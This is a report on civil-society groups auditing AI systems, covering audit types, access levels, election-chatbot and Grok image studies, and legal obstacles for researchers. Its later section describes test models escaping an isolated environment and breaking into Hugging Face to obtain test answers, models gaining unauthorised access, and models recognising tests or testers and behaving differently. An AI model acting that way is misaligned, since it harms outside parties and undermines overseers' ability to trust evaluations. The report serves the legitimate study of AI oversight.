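# Civil-society organisations as third-party auditors of AI systems

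## What does it mean for a civil-society group to audit an AI system?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, against a stated claim or standard. Companies audit their own systems, commercial firms sell audits, and a few government institutes test new models before release. Civil-society organisations also carry out audits. These organisations belong to neither the state nor the profit-making sector, and include research non-profits, rights groups, consumer associations and non-profit newsrooms. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, uses a wider definition that includes trade unions, academics and whistleblowers.

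Civil-society audits can differ greatly. In 2023 the research group AI Forensics and the rights organisation Amnesty International investigated, from outside the company, how TikTok's recommendation system might affect teenagers' health. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research non-profit METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, with the companies' participation and with access to the models' raw reasoning. Arguments about whether civil society should audit AI quickly become confused if people have different kinds of audit in mind.

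### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certification

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a definition from a recent MIT Press book, where an audit is a rigorous, systematic check of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on what the organisation says. Under both definitions, the auditor compares how things are with how somebody has said they should be, whether that is the company in its safety policy, a legislature or a standards body.

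An evaluation doesn't need a standard to judge the results against. Testers might give a model a hundred software flaws and report how many it manages to exploit. An auditor could include that test and also check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, on the model it released, and whether it followed its own rule for responding to a bad score. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions at several levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor reports that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, which is close to a plain evaluation. One level up, the auditor has reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its procedure for approving a release. By their full definition, no audit of a leading AI company existed as of December 2025, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among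 the first audits at the lowest level.

Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, complains that this literature conflates generating facts, for instance by testing a model, with analysing evidence, which means judging from the facts, most of them supplied by the company, whether the risk is acceptable. The two jobs may require quite different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation should do both. The distinction matters for civil society because a group can analyse evidence without access to a company's systems, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, does in its AI Safety Index, which grades developers.

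Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit in Washington, distinguishes two kinds. One searches for harms that nobody has thought of, and needs a varied group of testers who are free to try whatever they like. The other checks whether a particular safeguard holds, and may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A law that requires only "red-teaming" doesn't specify which kind a company must do, and neither kind fixes the problems it finds.

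In certification, a testing body checks a product against a set standard and, if it passes, grants a mark or permission to sell it as conforming. The best-known American mark, from Underwriters Laboratories, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. An audit can lead to a certificate, but it can also end in a list of problems with no verdict. Standards for the most advanced models are still new, so there is not yet much to certify them against.

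### From open-ended inquiry to a single number

Bogen's CDT spectrum sorts all these activities into four bands by how broad a question they address. In an exploratory inquiry into a company's hiring software, a group would ask applicants and recruiters how the software affects them, with no fixed list of harms. In a structured inquiry, it would work through a list, such as the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a focused inquiry, it would examine a single harm, such as discrimination against women, using statistics, interviews and a review of how recruiters use the scores. In a specific inquiry, it would calculate one figure and compare it with a threshold or benchmark.

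New York City's Local Law 144 sits at the specific end. It requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, and the auditor must work out an "impact ratio":

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. Tests for discrimination in American employment generally treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. These ratios are easy to compare between companies, and a regulator can base penalties on them. In a later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen accepts that the law has these advantages but considers it poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. A tool can also pass the statistical test while relying on stereotypes that don't show in its outputs.

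By contrast, critics can dismiss wide inquiries as unscientific, and a company that runs one on itself can easily avoid its worst topics. Bogen therefore wants wide inquiries to inform narrow ones, which seems right because somebody has to discover a harm before anybody can define a ratio to measure it.

### First, second and third parties

The other dimension of the CDT scheme is independence, which depends on how much the company controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor asks and what the public can read.

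In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In the report that METR reviewed, for example, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Most rules also call for self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice.

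In a second-party audit, the reviewer has a contract with the company. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, retained the auditing firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue published the result but required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing it, and the report did not disclose how much influence the company had over the wording. By contrast, when academics audited pymetrics, another hiring company, they published the contract and the budget, and their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results. The company could remove proprietary information but could not change the findings. Bogen notes that other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

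The Gender Shades study is a third-party audit in the strict sense. It measured how often commercial face-analysis systems got a person's gender wrong, broken down by gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit their choice of a single clear metric with prompting three major providers to substantially reduce the gaps between groups.

In practice, the line between second and third parties is blurry. In debates about advanced models, "third-party audit" means an examination by anyone who neither built, bought nor sells the system, with or without a contract, so METR counts as a third party. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, proposes minimum requirements for this looser usage. An evaluator should not belong to or answer to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or take payment that depends on the findings.

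### Two kinds of civil-society auditor

Specialist evaluators such as METR mainly run technical tests on AI models, usually by agreement with the developer (the company that trains the model). Some are companies rather than non-profits, so only part of this group belongs to civil society. They mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and increasingly for bad tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive. Brundage and colleagues found much less outside work on how developers govern themselves.

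Specialists tend to lack any right of access to the systems they audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Bogen discusses METR's earlier partnerships with AI companies under the heading of low independence, and reports that METR itself warned in 2024 against mistaking these partnerships for meaningful oversight.

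Amnesty belongs to the other kind, the public-interest groups, which speak for affected people or for rights in general and usually test products from outside the company. They look for discrimination, intrusions on privacy and effects on children, and Renaissance Numérique adds environmental damage to that list. They know the law and the people affected, but they are short of money and staff time. They usually see only the public version of a product and may not notice if the company changes it.

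Specialist evaluators and public-interest groups also want different things from an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and bring in missing expertise. That description suits specialist evaluators, but public-interest groups are more often collecting evidence for a regulator or a court. AI Forensics and Amnesty published their findings on TikTok in November 2023, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company in February 2024. The report didn't necessarily lead to the proceedings, but public-interest groups hope for this kind of outcome.

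The division isn't strict, since AI Forensics has serious technical skill and some civil-society groups specialise in red-teaming advanced models. Still, a rule that gives "civil society" access to AI companies without saying which kinds of group it means could easily end up admitting only the specialists.

### The life of a model

A language model passes through roughly seven stages, each with something for an outsider to examine. The right-hand column below draws mainly on Brundage and colleagues' catalogue of access types.

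| Stage | What the developer does | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decides the model's purpose, size and intended behaviour | Design documents, early risk assessments, the staff who made the decisions |
| Data | Collects and filters text, code and images | Summaries or samples of the data, filtering records |
| Training | Adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, first to predict the data and then to behave as intended | Training procedures, records of computing use |
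| Checkpoints | Saves copies of the model along the way | The copies themselves, including ones without safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Puts the model to work inside the company | Activity logs, monitoring tools, incident reports |
| Release | Adds safeguards and approves the launch | The finished model, the test results, minutes of the decision |
| Use | Runs and updates the product | Public outputs, complaints, data that users donate |

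The stages overlap. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and a company's own engineers may be using a model long before customers can. Anyone can examine a system at the stage in the last row, but for the stages above it, as Diakopoulos observes, an outsider needs an invitation or a law. Until recently, outsiders were often invited to test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for risks that arise during internal deployment. But earlier testing isn't better for every purpose. Bogen expects the most actionable findings to come after release, once a system is in use among real people.

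### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is roughly the access any customer has. This was enough for Gender Shades, and at the end of 2025 most evaluators of advanced models still had no more than this.

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model itself, including its weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer. The auditor can also, for example, retrain a copy slightly to test whether its safeguards hold. Gray-box access falls in between. It shows the auditor some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, but not its weights.

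Employee-equivalent access is access to the company more than to the model. The auditor can use internal systems, read documents and talk to staff, much as an employee could. An auditor might learn from staff that the safety team objected to the launch, even without access to the model's weights, whereas someone who had only the weights on a secure machine might never find out. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged this sort of access in 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's first arrangements fall short of it.

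### Three questions to ask of any audit

An auditor's access largely limits what it can conclude, whatever its reputation. Gender Shades examined systems' outputs, while METR saw the reasoning of models that companies were using internally.

Auditors differ in who can punish or reward them. Amnesty has no contract that TikTok could cancel, whereas an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and a firm like ORCAA needs clients.

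Audits also differ in whether anyone can compel the company to cooperate. When the US Department of Justice settled a case with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements, Meta had to engage an outside reviewer to check its quarterly reports against agreed metrics. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask a court to choose another. The settlement set out what information Meta had to hand over, and disputes could go to the court. Several AI companies have let outsiders test their models before release, but they have done so voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) notes, so they could stop.

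## What can civil-society groups find without the company's permission?

A group that audits from outside works with whatever the public can reach. It can ask a chatbot questions, collect the pictures an image generator posts online, or request records from a public body that uses the software. The company can't edit the findings, but it can dispute them, and companies often argue that the group tested the wrong thing.

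### Two early audits

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The maker, Northpointe, kept its formula secret, but the journalists used public-records law to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black people as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white people. Northpointe answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race, which was also broadly true. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score can't pass both tests when the two groups reoffend at different rates. American courts kept using COMPAS. ProPublica had shown that error rates differed by race, but people still had to decide which kind of fairness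 they wanted from a court.

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got the gender of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but the worst product got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time.

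Later in 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit to test whether naming the companies had made any difference. They also added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

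All three companies named in the first audit improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, were still doing badly. This is about as close to a controlled experiment on public shaming as the field has, but the first audit had not measured Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have been improving.

### Chatbots and voting rules

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a consultancy, Dewey Digital, to find out what answers voters would get from AI. The consultancy tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It copied its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people really type. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers (Gardner, 2026, *New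 Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

The study's main error rates come from an October sample, in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. When the questions were in Spanish, 32% of answers were a refusal, an error or a blank, against 14% for the same questions in English. Readers can check answers about voting logistics whatever the sponsor's leanings, because facts such as registration deadlines are public and the same for everybody. Some might wonder about those leanings because some of the study's other prompts repeated attacks on Democratic candidates only.

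Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method. It told NPR, which covered the test in November 2026, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API, the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own products. Researchers like the API because a script can send thousands of questions through it, but the app voters use may add extra instructions, filters or election notices. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results through the web interface. If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Still, only Anthropic knows which safeguards were running for each request, and an outside tester can do little more than test both interfaces and compare the results.

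An earlier test drew the same objection. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five AI models through developer interfaces. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the web versions don't always give the same answers. Meta told Quartz that they had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", saying its Llama 2 model was for developers and the public would use something else.

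A second test from 2026 helps to judge the first. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation, asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and five contained a false or misleading claim. For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts graded the replies by hand.

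In English, 12% of the ordinary answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9% in the other study. Another 16% were correct on the main point but left out something a voter would need. OpenAI's model gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Anthropic's 64%. The other study also found that ChatGPT did much better than Claude. None of the six models endorsed more than 4% of the false claims.

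That agreement makes it harder to dismiss either result as a fluke. It doesn't settle Anthropic's objection, because de la Fuente and colleagues also reached Claude through a developer interface, which they acknowledge may lack consumer safeguards. Meta offered no comparable interface, so the researchers opened clean accounts, typed the questions into its chatbot by hand and warned against comparing its scores directly with the rest. They asked each question only once, although a language model may answer differently the next time. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. These limitations probably don't explain a gap of 25 percentage points, but they may explain a gap of three or four.

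Companies sometimes respond to such tests. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch had already reported, in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, that its research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against German election misinformation in 2024. That work evidently did not make Copilot reliable on American voting rules two years later, so outside testers may have to repeat their tests for every election and in every language.

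### Counting Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress real women and children. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them.

On 2 January, AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Three days later it published Bouchaud (2026), *Grok Unleashed*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published its findings on 22 January. The New York Times published a separate count the same day in Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

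| Who counted | Images examined | How they sorted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | A Google AI model, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | An AI tool | 65% sexualised, including 101 images of children |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |

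The percentages differ partly because the three teams counted different things. The newspaper counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. CCDH included men and children, and counted swimwear as well as sexual poses. It also did not consider what users had asked for, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok generated from text alone. Even so, all three teams, using separate samples, found sexualised or scantily dressed people in a very large share of what Grok posted.

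CCDH's best-known number is its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. Grok produced about 4.6 million images in the eleven days, so the calculation is:

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4{,}600{,}000 \approx 23{,}000$$

The sample contained only 101 cases, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the true figure, and mistakes by the AI tool would widen it. People who repeat the number tend to drop these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's evidence doesn't support that wording, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the category includes images of children in swimwear, which may not legally count as abuse material. AI Forensics was more careful and declined to give a legal assessment.

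Bouchaud's smaller, earlier sample shows more clearly how the abuse worked. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, the person replying had not written the original post. In several cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, then other users told Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and it did. Among the images of people who looked 18 or younger, Bouchaud found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. AI Forensics kept a record of these outputs but did not publish them.

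X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and, about a week later, said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% in a new sample taken on 13 and 14 January. It's hard to say how much the auditors contributed to this, because victims were also protesting loudly and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. CCDH's estimate came out after the restrictions, so it can't have prompted them.

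The counts may matter more for the European Commission's investigation that followed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X has to assess its service's risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still running in early December 2026. Without outside counts, the Commission would have had less evidence to compare with X's own account of its risks.

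The auditors could see much less of what Grok did outside X. X's restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where, as Conger and colleagues note, people could keep making sexual images in private. AI Forensics worked with the magazine Wired and showed that these versions could produce far more explicit pictures than the one on X. Bouchaud reviewed about 800 archived links to content that people had made with Grok's separate image tool, and told Wired that nearly 10% of them appeared to be related to child sexual abuse. CCDH had estimated how much of this material users were making in total on X, but nobody could do the same from the archived links, because they aren't a random sample.

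### Conversations that outsiders can't read

Most chatbot use is private in the same way. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, wanted to know how chatbots treat people in a mental-health crisis. It couldn't read real conversations, so it simulated more than 50,000, each several turns long. In these, the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce measured dozens of models on 14 kinds of behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models from the leading companies were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or to reinforce delusions.

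Most of the chatbots would help write a farewell note or fiction about suicide even when the user's distress should have been obvious. Often the same reply urged the user to seek help and then supplied the text. A tester who only checked whether the chatbot gave a helpline number would have passed many of these replies.

Simulated users need to behave like real ones for the results to be useful, so Transluce asked the companies for help. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent anonymised patterns, though not the chats themselves, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. It also worked directly with Google. The audit was therefore no longer purely external, and Transluce had to trust OpenAI's and Anthropic's choice of what to share. Transluce could have run its conversations without the companies' permission, but it would have had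 to guess how people in distress write to a chatbot, and the companies could have dismissed the failures it found as unrealistic. Instead, OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports help to show where its safeguards hold up.

AlgorithmWatch used another method to study Instagram in 2020. It asked volunteers to install a browser add-on that copied the posts at the top of their feeds, then compared these with everything posted by the accounts the volunteers followed. In an early analysis, pictures of women in swimwear or underwear and of bare-chested men made up 21% of the posts by a group of professional creators, but 30% of the creators' posts that volunteers saw. This suggested Instagram was favouring such pictures, although only 26 volunteers took part in the analysis. Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed. By 2021 about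 1,500 people had installed the add-on.

### Threats, lawsuits and closed accounts

In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. It said the project broke Instagram's terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. It said the project also broke European privacy law, because the add-on collected posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted these people's data as soon as the data reached its server. Facebook said it might have to move to "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, and it did not think an organisation of its size could risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. In July it shut the project down and deleted the data.

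Facebook denied having threatened a lawsuit and said it had wanted to help the researchers comply. The privacy complaint had some basis, since people who post to friends may not expect a research group to collect their posts. But a brief, polite objection from the company was enough to end the work, and no judge or data-protection authority ever weighed the complaint against the public's interest in the findings.

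In the same month that AlgorithmWatch made the dispute public, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a similar add-on. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as its reason. The Commission publicly objected, saying the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

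In 2023 X sued CCDH for collecting data that showed a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A judge dismissed the case and X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical and that one appeared to doubt whether a non-profit could owe damages for publishing true information. CCDH audited Grok while the appeal was pending, but a group with less money or a more cautious board might not have done so. A platform can also block a project without suing. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into non-consensual AI images on the site.

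The risk of prosecution in the United States has fallen somewhat since 2021, when the Supreme Court decided that a person who may lawfully use a computer doesn't commit a hacking offence merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But a company can still sue for breach of contract when someone violates its terms of service, or close their account without going to court. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms.

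These rules affect chatbot tests too. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid people to extract its chatbots' output automatically. An election tester who wants thousands of answers from the version that voters see may have to type each question by hand or break the terms. Testers are allowed to use the developer interface instead, but companies can then give the same reply as Anthropic and Meta did.

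Image-generator companies have also closed accounts. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, sometimes from prompts that didn't name the film. Midjourney banned him, and when he opened new accounts to continue, it banned those too.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook for one on behalf of journalists and researchers who collected data from the site, but Facebook did not agree.

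In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The legal promise is not to sue over research that follows accepted rules, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting a flaw before publishing it. The technical promise is not to close researchers' accounts for such work. This second promise is harder to keep because a good-faith tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies don't choose their own critics. Failing that, companies should at least give banned researchers a reason and a fair appeal.

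OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had limited safe harbours when the proposal appeared. These were meant mainly for security research, such as finding a way to steal other customers' data, and didn't clearly protect people measuring bias or bad voting advice. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact limits stayed vague. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises gave the least protection to the testers who annoyed them most.

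Attempts to get protection by other routes have had mixed results. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' troubles came mostly from account bans and terms of service, which copyright law doesn't govern. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

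Even a broad safe harbour of this kind might not have protected the Instagram project. Longpre and colleagues proposed it for people who test a model through their own accounts. AlgorithmWatch was collecting other people's posts, so Facebook could still have raised the same privacy objection.

### Released products and unreleased models

Outside testers can make their strongest case when they only have to show that something happens. Grok put a teenager in a bikini in an image at a stranger's request, and no internal xAI document could disprove that. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a group that sends 2,400 questions and finds no serious problem may have missed the question that would have exposed one.

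Outside groups also can't see why a product fails. An image of a child in underwear doesn't show whether engineers removed a filter, never built one or had too few people to maintain it. Reporters relied on internal documents, not testing, when they reported that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle also cites an accusation that the model's training data included child abuse material, which nobody could confirm from its outputs alone.

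A group can't test an unreleased model without an invitation, because there is no account to open and there are no public posts to collect. If the company's own staff are using the model, its mistakes stay in internal logs. An outsider could test the previous version and hope the new one behaves similarly, but Transluce found large changes in behaviour between older and newer models, and the next change may not be an improvement. A public-interest group can also read what the company publishes about its tests, but the company decides what to include. AI Forensics took three days to collect, analyse and publish its Grok sample, which is very fast for an audit, but by then users had been asking Grok to undress people for more than a week.

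## Why would auditors need to see a model before it is finished?

A company makes most of its decisions about a model long before the public can use it. People who want auditors involved earlier argue that a model can do harm while only the company's staff are running it, and that the danger depends on both the model and how the company supervises it. They add that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and that little can be changed if a problem is found only days before launch. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided a real case for testing these arguments.

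### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. To measure the most they could do, it ran them without the usual safeguards, in an isolated environment that could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

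Apollo Research says that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this. The claim is literally correct because, of the two models involved, the one that drove most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no release version for an outsider to test.

The models' skill was less of a surprise, because ordinary outside testing had given some warning of it. Barry (2026) notes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI's statement cited British government tests in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, sustained long, multi-step attacks.

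An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor models under evaluation by default, which no test of a model's skill could have shown. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit security at technology companies, told him that the link to the package service meant the environment was never truly sealed off. A security auditor could have raised that problem from a diagram of the network, without prompting a model.

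It's much less clear that early access would have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's August technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI's staff already had all the access an auditor could ask for. An outsider with no research schedule to keep might have taken the signs more seriously, or made the same decision.

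Afterwards OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and June. It also excluded 19 July, when agents took control of a machine that their test environment ran on and then reached part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

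### Harm before release

In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anthropic had disclosed in April that a model it was using internally had gained access it wasn't supposed to have. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher.

The reported consequences of these cases were all limited, but they show that a model can affect people outside the company before it has any customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They warn against "abstraction errors", where an auditor tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might do well in every test and still be dangerous to run if nobody is reading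 the alerts.

### When a model recognises the test

A model with evaluation awareness can tell a test from real use, so it might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that tests now have to allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, and they use game theory to examine what a test result is worth in that case.

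A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that safe models always pass a certain test. Dangerous models fail it nine times in ten, unless they recognise it, in which case they always pass. If $r$ is how often a dangerous model recognises the test, then its chance of passing is $p = r + 0.1(1-r)$, and

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9}$$

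When $r$ is 20%, a pass cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%. When $r$ is 90%, a pass cuts it only to about 9%, so the auditor learns almost nothing.

Nobody knows the real value of $r$ for a dangerous model, but models do sometimes recognise tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1 to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also described models that searched their files for the grading script. Covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness that it was being tested and fell when they added it, as one would expect if awareness were hiding some bad behaviour.

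More realistic tests may help. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks with an opportunity to misbehave. The models rarely showed signs of recognising a test, and they did not scheme (covertly pursue goals the developer didn't intend) unless the prompts encouraged independent action or gave them a hidden goal. These findings are reassuring about Gemini and weaken the claim that test results have become worthless. But the researchers work for Google and built the tasks inside its research code, which an outside tester would need Google's permission to use.

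### When a model recognises the tester

A model may also respond to who is asking. In August 2026 Transluce published an experiment on this, which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, describe in detail. Coding assistants often have the user's name to hand. Claude Code, for instance, passes the model the email address of the user's account. The researchers made up accounts for 280 people in four groups of 70:

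- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI, such as athletes and musicians
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

Each "user" then gave Claude the same four kinds of task. In one, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the list, and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded another answer out of ten, or responded to a request that might be harmful. There were 100 items in each set-up, and the right response never depended on who was asking.

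With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It refused about as many borderline requests. These average differences are small, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Some individuals made much more difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated those from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues describe Askell's 5.0 points as nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary range. That number is so large partly because ordinary users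 barely differed from one another, and the standard deviation works out at roughly two-thirds of a point.

The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. One Chinese model, GLM-4.6, did so 64% of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, yet their answers still shifted, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would probably miss the effect.

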